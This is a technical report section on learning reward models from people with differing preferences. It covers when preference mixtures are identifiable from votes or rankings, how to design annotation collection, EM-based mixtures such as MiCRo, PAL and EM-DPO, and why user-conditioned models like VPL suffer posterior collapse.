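No number of anonymous pairwise votes is enough to tell apart a population in which 20% want the exact opposite of what the other 80% want and a population in which 60% want what that 80% want and 40% have no preference. Exactly opposite preferences are rare among preferences chosen at random, but they naturally describe people who disagree about one thing, such as length.

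Pooled votes can still show that a single reward model is wrong. Suppose the 80% group assigns rewards of 0, 2 and 4 to a short, a medium and a detailed answer, and the 20% group assigns the reverse. The medium answer then wins 0.73 of the votes against the short one, and the detailed answer wins the same share against the medium one. A single reward model fits each result with a reward gap of about 1, so it predicts a gap of about 2 between the detailed and short answers, with the detailed one winning 0.88 of the votes. The actual share is 0.79. Both populations in the equation above produce this lower share, so the votes rule out one shared reward function but don't show what should replace it.

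Preferences that the groups share help to distinguish the possible mixtures of groups. In the running example everybody values truth at 3, so the groups are not exact opposites once some answers are false. When a detailed false answer competes with a short true one, the false answer wins 22% of the votes if 20% of users like brevity, and 18% if 40% of users do not care about length. The difference would reach two standard errors after about 500 votes on that pair. Even then, the inference is valid only if each group follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, because a few careless annotators could produce the same 4-point difference.

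A developer can avoid this dependence by asking people for more than a choice between two options. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. A person picks a favourite from the whole set with probability proportional to e^r, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that full rankings of four or more options strictly identify two groups. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, found several kinds of answer that take less effort to give and are also enough. The table summarises the results for two groups when the data don't record who gave each answer.

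| What people supply | Are two groups identifiable? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise votes among four or fewer options | No | Counting argument above |
| Pairwise votes on every pair of five or more options | Generically | Zhang and colleagues |
| The best of three, for all triples of four or more options | Generically | Zhang and colleagues |
| The best of two, of three and of four options | Strictly | Zhao and Xia |
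| A ranked top three, or a ranked top two plus pairwise votes | Strictly | Zhao and Xia |
| Full rankings of four or more options | Strictly | Zhao and colleagues |

Rankings work for the same reason as repeated labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a ranked list contains several pairwise preferences that certainly came from one person. The developer can therefore link these preferences without knowing who the person was.

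Asking each person to pick the best of three answers is the smallest change to an ordinary labelling task. Suppose the evenly split users choose among the short, medium and detailed answers, again with steps of 2. A person who likes detail picks the detailed answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%, and a person who likes brevity does the reverse. The pooled shares are 44% detailed, 12% medium and 44% short, whereas indifferent users would pick each answer 33% of the time. The split is therefore visible in the medium answer's low share, with only one choice from each person.

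Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that a single choice among three options from each person can identify even a continuous distribution of preferences. The result requires that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that the options vary enough in those features, that the options a person sees do not depend on their preferences, and that the distribution of preferences does not have extremely heavy tails.

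Their experiment suggests a modest gain in practice. They simulated three personality types, with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, and made the first two exact opposites. Each simulated user gave one answer. The researchers sorted users into types and trained a language model for each. With choices between two phrases, the best models for the two opposed types predicted 52% and 55% of those types' held-out choices. With choices among three, they predicted 58% for both. Models trained on a large dataset with the true types known reached 76% and 77%. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in any choice among three, so the experiment is a weak test of the theory.

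Zhao and colleagues proved that even full rankings of fewer than 2k options cannot strictly identify k groups, so three groups need at least six options. Generic identifiability is less demanding once there are at least six options. Six are enough for two groups, eight for six groups and ten for 24. They apply the result to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. Four blocs would need at least eight candidates for strict identifiability, and the generic result does not cover rankings of only five. A different set of blocs might therefore explain the same ballots equally well.

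Apart from the theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use, these results concern a fixed list of options that many people compare. Data for language models usually have thousands of prompts with two responses each, which gives one preference share per prompt, pooled across groups. Recovering the groups then requires something that connects the prompts, either a reward function that generalises across them or a record of which labels came from the same person.

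### Learning from anonymous labels

Kalra and colleagues claim that their method, P3L, learns from a crowd's conflicting preferences without annotator identities. It first learns a numerical description of each recorded behaviour, without using the preference labels. For every comparison, it then takes the difference between the descriptions of the chosen and rejected behaviours, and finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. Instead of using identities, P3L assumes that everyone's reward is approximately a weighted sum of those directions.

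This is a strong assumption, because the labels have little influence on the directions. Reversing a label only flips the sign of a difference, which doesn't change the variation along a direction when it is measured from zero. The usual calculation also subtracts the average difference, and labels can affect the result only through that step. The method therefore finds the ways in which the recorded behaviours vary, which may not be the ways in which people disagree. If the recordings vary mostly in speed while people disagree about safety, the main direction will be speed.

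P3L does not contradict the theorems, because it never estimates group sizes or assigns old votes to groups. A new user must still answer queries before the system can set their weights, so the system links labels to a person during use instead of during training. Without identities, test accuracy was still 1 to 10 points lower on five of six simulated control tasks.

### Choices for the person collecting the data

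**Annotator identifiers.** A random code for each annotator can link their labels without revealing a name or any demographic information. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes the resulting statistical problem, in which each user compares a random sample of pairs and users in the same cluster share one set of Bradley-Terry rewards. Identifiers also let researchers estimate preferences separately before deciding how to combine them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) does this for each party that supplied comparisons.

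**Labels per person.** With an even split, one label on a divergent pair gives 88% confidence about which group a person belongs to, and two matching labels give 98%. With an 80/20 split, one vote for brevity gives only 65% confidence that the voter belongs to the smaller group, and two such votes give 93%. Recovering a person's whole reward function takes many more labels. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the number of varied pairs a person must label grows with the number of parameters that function has.

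With a fixed labeling budget, collecting more labels per person means recruiting fewer people. Two thousand labels could come from 1,000 people who label two pairs each or from 100 people who label twenty. The second design gives more information about each person, but it has a 12% chance of including two or fewer members of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, propose recording how long each choice took as well as the label, since a quick answer tends to indicate a strong preference. Their theorem shows that a one-layer transformer cannot adapt to a new person from binary labels alone, even with unlimited examples, if it must turn a summary of the labels into rewards by a fixed linear formula. They claim that this holds for any model, which the theorem does not show. If the pairs vary in every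 relevant feature, the summary does determine the person's rewards, but recovering them takes a nonlinear formula. Response time is worth recording because it is easy to collect, but the theorem does not show that it is necessary.

**Shared prompts.** If people label only prompts they wrote themselves, differences in their choices may come from the prompts. This practice also violates the condition that the options a person sees should not depend on what the person likes. Having everyone label a common set of pairs solves both problems. The set should contain pairs on which people are likely to disagree. In the running example, two of the six pairs are divergent, so if a person labels two pairs drawn independently at random, both are divergent only one time in nine.

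Oversampling a small group reduces the random error in its estimates. A group that makes up 10% of the population supplies about 100 people in a random sample of 1,000, and recruiting 400 would halve that error. The developer needs something observable to recruit by, such as language or a screening question, and should record the sampling rates so that it can weight the groups back to their true shares later. If an 80/20 population supplies equal numbers from each group, the weights are 1.6 for the larger group and 0.4 for the smaller. Oversampling can make matters worse if the data doesn't identify each person's group, because it moves the data towards an even split, where opposed votes cancel completely.

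**No majority vote before training.** If random panels of annotators label each pair of true answers in the 80/20 example and the developer keeps only the winning label, the detailed answer's share of labels rises from 0.73 with single votes to 0.82 with panels of three and 0.87 with panels of five. The fitted reward gap rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then 1.9. The 80% have a true gap of 2, so panels of five produce almost the same result on this pair as training on the majority's votes alone. In the evenly split population, the winning labels would still split evenly, but the developer would have discarded the links between labels that could show why.

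*Hidden Consensus* (2026) also argues that the failure comes from the step that turns varied judgements into one target, not from the disagreement itself. It proposes recording each judgement together with the prompt, the responses, the evaluator's context and their interpretation of the question. A developer can compute a majority label from these records later, but can't recover the individual votes from a majority label.

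### Datasets that keep individual labels

Three public datasets illustrate these choices. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Lily Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, Community Alignment. The third, DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), contains safety ratings and no comparisons. The table describes the part of DICES with the most overlap between raters.

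| Dataset | People | What each person does | Do different people judge the same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, from 75 countries | Talks to several language models and scores their answers | Rarely, since people write their own prompts |
| Community Alignment | More than 3,000, from five countries | Picks the best of four answers | Yes, for a subset of prompts |
| DICES | 123, from the United States | Rates the safety of 350 conversations | Always |

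PRISM links 8,011 conversations with 21 models to detailed profiles of the participants. Kirk and colleagues found that the models' ranking depended on who was in the sample. The dataset suits the study of individuals, but its design makes it hard to separate a person's taste from their choice of topic.

The Community Alignment dataset, with almost 200,000 comparisons, comes closest to the conditions in the theorems, because people choose among more than two answers and some prompts have many annotators. Before collecting it, Lily Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. If the candidate answers are all alike, annotators cannot express disagreement, however many labels they give. The researchers therefore prompted a model to produce different answers to each question, and found that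 alignment methods then learned varied preferences better.

Every rater in DICES rated all 350 conversations, so a researcher can compare any two raters on the full set. But there are few raters, and a group that makes up 5% of a panel that size would have about six members.

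## Fitting a separate reward model for each group

If the comparisons contain enough information to tell groups apart, the most direct way to represent the groups is to fit one reward function to each, which gives a mixture of reward models. The builder rarely knows who belongs to which group, so the fitting procedure has to estimate the memberships and the reward functions together. The usual procedure is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the memberships from the current reward functions and refitting the reward functions to those memberships.

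### The likelihood and the steps

For each comparison that person h labelled, let c be the chosen response and d the rejected one. The probability that model k gives to all of this person's choices is

L_hk = Π σ(r_k(c) − r_k(d)), multiplied over the comparisons that h labelled.

With K models and weights α₁ to α_K, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

L = Π (α₁ L_h1 + … + α_K L_hK), multiplied over all people h.

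Each person's choices enter as one block, so the formula assumes that they all came from the same reward function. This is how the fit uses the links between a person's labels. EM then raises the likelihood in five steps:

1. Choose the number of models, K.
2. Give each reward model different starting values, and set the weights, for example to 1/K each.
3. In the E-step, compute the probability that each person belongs to each model: q_hk = α_k L_hk / (α₁ L_h1 + … + α_K L_hK).
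4. In the M-step, refit every model k to all the comparisons, counting those of person h with weight q_hk, and set α_k to the average of q_hk over people.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

This is soft assignment, because a person's data can train several models at once. Hard assignment assigns each person to only one model, normally the one with the highest q_hk. Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF but leave out the weights, so each person goes to the model with the highest L_hk. Hard assignment takes less computation, since each comparison trains only one model, but it ignores how uncertain each person's assignment is.

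### One round with numbers

Suppose that, partway through fitting, the larger group's model has weight 0.8 and gives the short answer a probability of 0.3 against the detailed one. The smaller group's model has weight 0.2 and gives the short answer 0.9. For a person who chose the short answer once, the E-step gives the smaller group a probability of

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.43.

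For a person who chose it four times in five, the probability is

0.2 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7) = 0.74.

With one label per person, hard assignment by q_hk therefore sends everybody to the larger group, even those who chose the short answer, and the smaller group's model gets no data. MaxMin-RLHF drops the weights, which instead sends everyone who chose the short answer to the smaller group's model, although 57% of them belong to the larger group.

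Soft assignment avoids both extremes, but the smaller group's model still trains largely on other people's data. If the two probabilities above are accurate and each person gave one label, only 39% of that model's training weight comes from true members. This does no harm on length, because the weighted data reproduce the probability of 0.9 exactly. But the M-step applies the same weights to each person's other labels. Suppose everybody also chose once between a formal and a casual reply, with the smaller group picking the formal one 90% of the time and the larger group 30%, and the two models do not yet differ on tone. After the M-step, the smaller group's model predicts the formal reply with probability 0.53 instead of 0.9. With five labels on length from each person, the true members' share of the training weight rises to 83% and the prediction to 0.80.

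A reward model generalises from one kind of comparison to another, so the larger group's labels can also change what the smaller group's model predicts about length. If the probability that model gives the short answer fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the probability that the person who chose short four times in five belongs to the smaller group would drop from 0.74 to 0.40. Hard assignment would then move them to the larger group, and their labels would no longer train the smaller group's model. Even for a person who chose the short answer all five times, the probability of belonging to the smaller group would be only 0.51.

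### How a mixture collapses

Loss of members is one of several ways in which a mixture can end up with fewer groups than its builder intended.

| Failure | Typical cause | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A model has no people | Hard assignment with few labels per person | Its weight is near zero and its parameters stop changing |
| Two models become copies | Starting values too close together | Their predictions on held-out pairs coincide |
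| One group occupies two models | More models than groups, or careful and careless members of one group | The two models rank pairs alike but differ in the size of the reward gaps |
| Clusters follow topic or noise | People labelled different prompts, or too few labels each | The same person changes cluster when they label new prompts |

The fitted models can end up as copies of each other because EM cannot separate models that start out identical. The E-step gives every person the same group probabilities, equal to the mixture weights, so the M-step refits every model to the same mix of people and the models stay identical.

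EM can also stay at poor starting values when each person gives only one label. In the example above, the short answer wins 42% of pooled votes (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). Starting probabilities of 0.5 for the smaller group and 0.4 for the larger, with the same weights, also give 42%. These values fit the pooled votes as well as the true ones do, so EM stops immediately and never recovers the smaller group's preference for brevity.

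A mixture can also fail if it uses the wrong hidden variable. *RE-PO* (2025) runs EM on preference data, but its E-step estimates whether each label is correct instead of which group each annotator belongs to. It then updates each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct. Suppose a single reward model gives the short answer a probability of 0.3, and an annotator with a starting reliability of 0.9 chooses it four times in five. If the reward model stays fixed, the annotator's reliability falls to 0.83, 0.72, 0.59 and then 0.46. Below 0.5, the procedure treats each of their labels as more likely wrong than right before taking the responses into account. The annotator's consistent preference for short answers then counts as evidence that detailed ones are better, as with the reliability models described earlier.

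### Remedies and their costs

Running EM from several starts and keeping the fit with the highest likelihood protects against duplicate models and poor starts. Each start requires a full fit, which is practical if the models share a frozen network and differ only in a small final layer, called a head. Shen and colleagues trained such heads for MiCRo in at most four hours on four graphics processors. However, these heads can separate groups only by features that the frozen network already computes.

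Balanced assignment ensures that every model has data to train on. A builder can cap the number of people per model or, as MiCRo does, penalize uneven weights. The penalty is based on the assumption that groups are similar in size. If the two models in the example above were fixed at 0.3 and 0.9 and the dataset were made up of such pairs, MiCRo's penalty at its published strength would raise the smaller group's estimated weight from 0.20 to 0.38, and the added weight would come from members of the larger group.

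Collecting more labels per person improves the E-step directly, as the rise from 39% to 83% shows, but a fixed budget then covers fewer people. If more labels aren't available, the E-step can at least be restricted to pairs on which the starting models disagree, since the other pairs provide little information about which group a person belongs to. This works only if the starting models are roughly right about where the groups differ.

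To choose the number of models, a builder can fit several values of K and compare them on held-out choices. Some of each person's labels should be used to estimate their group membership, and the rest to test the predictions. If the test uses only the overall mixture weights, it measures how well the mixture predicts pooled votes, which a single reward model may predict just as well.

Small groups are easy to miss even then. If 5% of people have a reward gap of −2 on a pair and the other 95% have +2, knowing everyone's group lowers the average loss on such pairs only from 0.44 to 0.37. The builder should therefore also compare the accuracy for each model's own members, though each figure will then be based on fewer held-out choices.

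### The clustering test in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their version of EM on the GPT-4 annotators described earlier, with one dataset for each pair of opposed preferences (simple or expert, concise or informative, friendly or unfriendly). Each group had 30 annotators for training and 10 for testing. They fitted two reward models to the 60 training annotators, and after the fourth iteration every annotator was in the correct cluster. They report similar results on all three datasets.

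The result shows that the procedure can work, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew that there were two groups, made them equal in size and gave them opposite instructions, so most pairs probably helped to identify an annotator's group. Each simulated annotator also kept the same preference throughout. Such a problem is easy. In the report's running example, with two equal groups, reward gaps of +2 and −2, and five labels per person on divergent pairs, two correct reward models would misplace about 1.4% of people.

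The 80/20 population in the running example is harder. Only two of its six pairs are divergent, so five randomly chosen pairs include, on average, fewer than two that give any information about length. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the group sizes from 1:1 to 10:1 when they tested single reward models, but ran the clustering test only on equal groups. That test therefore gives little evidence that EM finds a minority, which is the case that matters most for mode collapse.

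### MiCRo: weights that depend on the prompt

An ordinary mixture gives each reward model the same weight on every prompt. MiCRo instead has a small network, the router, which sets the weights from the prompt x. For each comparison, Shen and colleagues minimise

−log (f₁(x) σ(r₁(c) − r₁(d)) + … + f_K(x) σ(r_K(c) − r_K(d))),

where f_k(x) is the router's weight for model k, and add the balancing penalty. They train the reward models and the router together by gradient descent, without separate E-steps and M-steps. The formula treats each comparison on its own, so it makes no use of which choices came from the same person. It can separate preferences only to the extent that prompts hint at them or the vote shares rule out a single reward function.

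In a second stage, the reward models stay fixed, and the router receives extra text that describes what the user wants, such as a technically accurate explanation. Shen and colleagues use the Hedge algorithm, which multiplies each model's weight by

(the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice)^(1/τ)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. At τ = 1 this is the E-step for a single comparison, and the example above would again give 0.43. The experiments used τ = 0.001 or less. At 0.001, a model that gave the recorded choice a probability of 0.61 gains a factor of more than ten million over one that gave it 0.60. Each comparison thus goes almost entirely to one model. The router learns to predict these assignments from the prompt and the extra text, which averages out some of the noise in them.

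Shen and colleagues first evaluated the reward models one at a time. Taking the best model for each rating criterion gave an average accuracy of 0.921 on the RPR dataset and 0.811 on HelpSteer2. These averages are upper limits for a router that chooses one model per criterion, because the best models were picked by their scores on the test data. The reported margins imply accuracies of about 0.87 and 0.80 for a mixture with fixed weights. The full system, which has to choose its weights from the context, reached the 0.822 and 0.783 reported earlier.

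The full system beat a single reward model on RPR overall, but not on every criterion. It raised accuracy on scientific rigour from 0.33 to 0.81 and on clarity from 0.47 to 0.92, but lowered it on storytelling from 0.84 to 0.75. Another way of setting the weights, which used 16 labelled pairs from the test data for each criterion, did better on the same dataset, reaching 0.897. A few choices therefore seem to have been more informative than a written description. Each RPR criterion has only 53 to 104 test pairs, so differences of a few points on a single criterion mean little.

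The separate scores also suggest that ten reward models can represent far fewer than ten distinct preferences. On RPR, three of the models score above 0.90 on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy but at most 0.33 on creativity. Six others score at least 0.70 on creativity but below 0.23 on rigour, and the remaining one falls in between. HelpSteer2's five models also divide into two sets, one better on helpfulness and correctness and the other on verbosity and complexity. Models with similar scores may still make different predictions, but the similarity is a reason to check.

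Near-identical models may still be useful during training. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on RPR was lower with one or five models, then stayed stable as they added more. This may be because surplus models act as extra starting points. But in the second stage, the router needs more context-labelled examples to choose among them. Shen and colleagues suggest removing models whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated.

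A router that takes the prompt as input also makes it easier for clusters to follow topics. One reward model might specialise in programming questions and another in stories, even if all users want the same things. Comparing the models on the same prompt is more informative than comparing the prompts on which each has the largest weight. If two models rank answers to the same question in opposite orders, and people also rank them in opposite orders, the split probably reflects a difference in preferences.

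### People who belong to several groups

The E-step gives the probability that a person belongs wholly to each group, which is easy to misread as a degree of membership. A value of 0.43 for the smaller group means that the person has a 43% chance of belonging to it, not that 43% of their taste is that group's.

The difference becomes clear as labels accumulate. A person might choose the short answer 60% of the time, halfway between the 30% and 90% that the two models predict. After 50 labels, 30 of them for the short answer, the E-step puts this person in the larger group with a probability above 99.9%. That group's model predicts the short answer only 30% of the time, so it predicts this person's choices poorly.

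Mixed membership gives each person their own weights over the reward models:

P_h(a ≻ b) = w_h1 σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + … + w_hK σ(r_K(a) − r_K(b)).

The person above then has a weight of 0.5 on each model, and the prediction is correctly 0.6. Hard clusters are better when people form separate camps, because a builder only has to identify a new user's camp. Mixed membership needs K − 1 numbers for every person, so it takes more labels and can fit noise. The choice can also affect who counts as a minority. Under hard clustering, someone who shares the larger group's views on most subjects and the smaller group's on one will lose that one preference.

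Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, build mixed membership on the ideal point model from psychology. It represents answers and people as points in a space, and assumes that a person prefers the nearer of two answers. Each person's ideal point u_h is a weighted average of K shared prototypes p₁ to p_K, with weights that cannot be negative and add up to 1:

u_h = w_h1 p₁ + … + w_hK p_K

P_h(a ≻ b) = g(‖b − u_h‖² − ‖a − u_h‖²),

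where g is an increasing function such as σ, and a and b stand for the learned positions of the two answers. Suppose length runs from 0 for a short answer to 1 for a detailed one, and the prototypes sit at the two ends. A person with equal weights has an ideal point of 0.5 and prefers a medium answer. Averaging two opposite straight-line rewards would instead leave that person indifferent to length. A second version of the method lets the prototypes change with the prompt and measures closeness by angle.

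Training adjusts the positions, the prototypes and everyone's weights together, with no separate E-step. For a new person, the method keeps the positions and prototypes fixed and estimates only that person's weights from a few comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, more prototypes required more comparisons. They also found that with too few comparisons per training user, several prototypes could be less accurate than one.

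PAL did well when the experimenters created the groups themselves. In one test, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of generated images and gave two simulated groups different colour preferences. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices in one setting, against 75.4% for a single reward model. On real comparisons of text summaries, accuracy was 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten. The largest gain, 0.38 percentage points, is too small to justify a mixture on its own.

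The disappointing result may be due to the data. The summary dataset came from labellers who followed a strict rubric, and its collectors kept only those who agreed sufficiently with the researchers. In the image dataset that Chen and colleagues used, labellers disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person had labelled. Such data can't show whether PAL would recover ordinary disagreement, because the collection process had removed most of it. A builder should therefore measure disagreement before fitting a mixture.

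### Rankings in robot learning

Robotics researchers used mixtures for a related problem, in which one person's goals can change between tasks. Myers and colleagues therefore assign a reward function to each ranking, not to each person. In their experiments, people ranked six recorded robot movements at a time, and the method assumed two reward functions. Instead of using EM, the method samples from a probability distribution over the reward functions and weights that could explain the rankings so far. It then picks the next six movements whose ranking is expected to reveal the most about the mixture.

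In simulations with 100 pairs of reward functions, the error of the two-function model fell over 15 rankings, while that of a single function did not. Myers and colleagues also ran a study with 24 participants on a simulated lunar lander. Participants followed randomly assigned instructions to rank for either a soft landing or staying in the air as long as possible. The algorithm did not see these instructions. Nine or ten rankings of actively chosen questions worked as well as 15 rankings of random ones. In a second study, 26 people worked in pairs to rank a robot's ways of putting away a banana, and choosing questions actively saved about 10% of the rankings.

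These experiments suggest that rankings are an efficient source of data when the features and the number of groups are known. The results transfer less well to language models, where a reward is not a weighted sum of a few known features and ranking six long answers takes much more effort.

### Fitting the mixture to policies

Builders can also skip the reward models and fit a separate policy for each group. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward function. It relies on the relation given earlier, that the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Turning the relation round gives the reward gap that a policy implies:

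r(a) − r(b) = β (log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))),

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting one. The same E-step therefore works for policies, with this gap in place of the reward model's.

EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, uses this to estimate the user types and a policy for each type together. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the change to moving from a single-winner election to a multi-winner one. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) adapts the procedure to large datasets by running it on small random batches. For each batch, it computes how likely each policy is to account for each comparison, updates the policies with those probabilities as weights, recomputes the implied rewards and then updates the mixture weights. Each item in a batch is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, so each assignment rests on one comparison. Without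 a record of who made the comparison or an informative prompt, the assignment remains as uncertain as the 0.43 in the first example.

Fitting policies directly removes a training stage, but the builder must train and store a language model, or at least a set of adjustments to one, for every group. A separate reward model is also easier to inspect before it influences any output. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that EM-DPO adds a lot of complexity, has no guarantees and needs extra assumptions to identify the types from the data. It instead proposes training one policy for the average reward, which can require as little as pairs of labels known to come from the same annotator. This requires less than recovering the groups, but the resulting policy does not represent them separately.

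## Conditioning one reward model on a user vector, and why the vector gets ignored

A mixture needs a separate reward function for each group, and the builder has to choose how many. The alternative is to train one reward model on everybody's comparisons and give it a user vector as an extra input. The same answer can then score high for one person and low for another, while anything the model learns from one group about which answers are true improves its scores for the rest. The builder doesn't have to choose the number of groups, because people's vectors may form two clusters, ten or none.

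Poddar and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), in 2024. VPL helps only if the vector carries information about the user and the reward model uses that information. In several later experiments neither condition held, and the trained model was in effect a single reward model.

### How Variational Preference Learning works

VPL trains two networks together. The encoder turns some of a person's past choices into a user vector, and the decoder scores a response given that vector. For each labelled comparison, training goes through these steps:

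1. Draw up to eight other comparisons that the same person labelled. These are the context.
2. Use a language model to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each context pair, and an attention layer combines the pairs into one summary.
3. Have the encoder compute from this summary a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every number in the user vector. The vector had 512 numbers in the GPT-2 experiments and 1,024 with Llama-2.
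4. Draw the user vector z at random from these normal distributions. A large s expresses uncertainty about the person, for example after answers that everyone would have given.
5. Join z to the embedding of each of the two new responses and have the decoder compute r(a, z) and r(b, z). The predicted probability that the person prefers a is σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)).
6. Adjust both networks to lower the loss.

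The loss for one comparison has two terms:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + w × KL, where KL = ½ Σ (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²), summed over the numbers in the vector.

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with the reward model also conditioned on the user vector. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's distribution lies from the prior, a standard normal distribution shared by all users. It is zero when every μ is 0 and every s is 1. Penalising it discourages the encoder from memorising individuals and keeps the vectors in a known region, so that a vector drawn from the prior represents a plausible user. The weight w sets the penalty's strength.

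The vector z affects a prediction only if it interacts with the response. A reward term that depends on z alone is the same for both responses and cancels in r(a, z) − r(b, z). To predict that one user prefers short answers and another detailed ones, the decoder has to learn that z changes how length affects the reward.

Comparisons only weakly constrain the scale of rewards, and the fitted scale differed greatly from one user vector to another. This caused a further problem when Poddar and colleagues trained policies on these rewards. They replaced the raw reward with the average probability that the user prefers the response to each of a sample of other responses, which always lies between 0 and 1. This average is a Borda count for one person instead of a population.

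### Results on simulated users

The main language test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 response pairs with scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues used it to simulate users who each prefer the response that scores higher on a single attribute. UF-P-2 has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four attributes. The table shows the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

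| Data and language model | Single reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, GPT-2 | 49.84% | 74.75% |
| UF-P-4, GPT-2 | 53.48% | 61.49% |
| UF-P-2, Llama-2 7B | 47.17% | 76.41% |

On data from the honesty user alone, where there was nothing to personalise, VPL matched a single model (77.16% against 77.04%). It also tolerated unreliable answers. It still beat the single model when a quarter of the context labels were flipped at test time, and matched it when half were flipped, which leaves no information about the user. In a simulated household where 100 users ranked five places to put a bowl, VPL also did much better than the models that did not identify the user.

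Each of these users, however, is a rating criterion applied without exception. The researchers also drew every context from a small fixed pool (100 comparisons for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2), so the encoder only had to interpret choices on familiar comparisons, not arbitrary past choices. They say that realistic preference data from diverse people did not yet exist at the scale they needed.

Poddar and colleagues set w to 0 for both UF-P datasets, so the gains in the table come from the first term alone, with no penalty on the information the vector carries.

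### When a vector costs more than it saves

When VPL suffers posterior collapse, the encoder gives every user a distribution with μ near 0 and s near 1. With a large enough w, this solution has the lowest loss.

In the earlier example, two groups of equal size choose the more detailed of two true answers with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. Knowing the voter's group lowers the average loss per predicted label by 0.33 nats, from 0.693 to 0.365. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.

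A vector has to carry at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information to tell two equal groups apart, and the average KL is never smaller than the information carried. Normal distributions need a somewhat larger KL. For example, a one-number vector with means of +0.9 and −0.9 for the two groups and a standard deviation s of 0.44 has a KL of 0.83 nats and still leaves about a 2% chance of confusing the groups.

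At w = 1, ignoring the vector therefore gives a lower total loss if the model predicts one label per KL penalty, since using the vector reduces the prediction loss by 0.33 but adds a penalty of at least 0.69. With three labels per penalty, the reduction is 0.98, and ignoring the vector gives a higher total loss. With two labels, the totals are nearly equal. VPL applies the KL penalty once for every predicted label, so w = 1 favours ignoring the vector. Lowering w to 1/n has the same effect as spreading one penalty over n labels.

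As one group gets smaller, the number of predicted labels needed to justify the vector rises, from 2.1 for equal groups to 2.3 for an 80/20 split and 2.8 for a 95/5 split. With the 80/20 split, knowing the group reduces the loss by 0.22 nats per label, but encoding it in the vector adds at least 0.50 nats. With the 95/5 split, these figures are 0.07 and 0.20. Agreement between the groups has a larger effect. If only one comparison in ten is divergent, the average reduction for equal groups drops to 0.033 nats per label, and it takes 21 predicted labels to offset the loss added by the vector.

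### Collapse at weights close to zero

Kim and Kim found that VPL also collapsed when w was between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. They used two Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and their own versions of the UF-P datasets. At the largest of these weights, the 0.69 nats needed to distinguish two groups add about 0.00002 to the loss, while distinguishing them lowers the loss on a divergent pair by about 16,000 times that amount.

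An encoder can store information redundantly, which raises the KL penalty. If all 1,024 numbers in the vector repeated the same fact about the user, each with a KL of 0.83 nats, the total would be 850 nats. At w = 0.00003 this would add 0.026 to the loss, roughly the average reduction in loss when one pair in ten is divergent. At w = 0.0000003 it would add only 0.0003. If the KL penalty caused the collapse, VPL should have done best at the smallest weight, but at that weight it collapsed on both datasets and with both models.

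Kim and Kim suggest that the vector is unstable early in training because labels are noisy and ambiguous and varied texts are hard to compress into one vector, so the decoder learns to ignore it. Their experiments do not isolate this cause. VPL collapsed on UF-P-4 when they flipped a quarter of the labels, but it had also collapsed without the flips. When they cut the context to two to four pairs, some of the vector's numbers began to vary between users again, although less information should have made collapse worse. VPL's accuracy was still no better than a single model's.

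Their other explanation is that the decoder already receives the full prompt and response, and can raise the likelihood without using z. This problem is well known in variational autoencoders, the family of models from which VPL takes its objective, where a powerful decoder can reproduce the input without the latent vector. But if two users choose opposite responses to the same prompt, a preference model's decoder cannot predict both choices without information about the user. A strong decoder can therefore explain why training makes progress for a while without the vector, but a solution that uses the vector would still have a lower loss.

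The explanation that fits best is that the encoder learns too slowly. It gets its learning signal only through the decoder. At first its vectors have little to do with what people want, so they add noise to the predictions, and the decoder lowers its loss by reducing their influence. Changing the vector then hardly alters any prediction, which leaves the encoder almost nothing to learn from. Only the KL term still acts on it, and even a tiny weight on that term is enough to pull μ to 0 and s to 1. In Kim and Kim's plots, the means and variances carry some signal at first and then drift to the prior, as we would expect if this explanation were right. They did not test it directly, for example by giving the encoder extra training steps or by setting w to 0.

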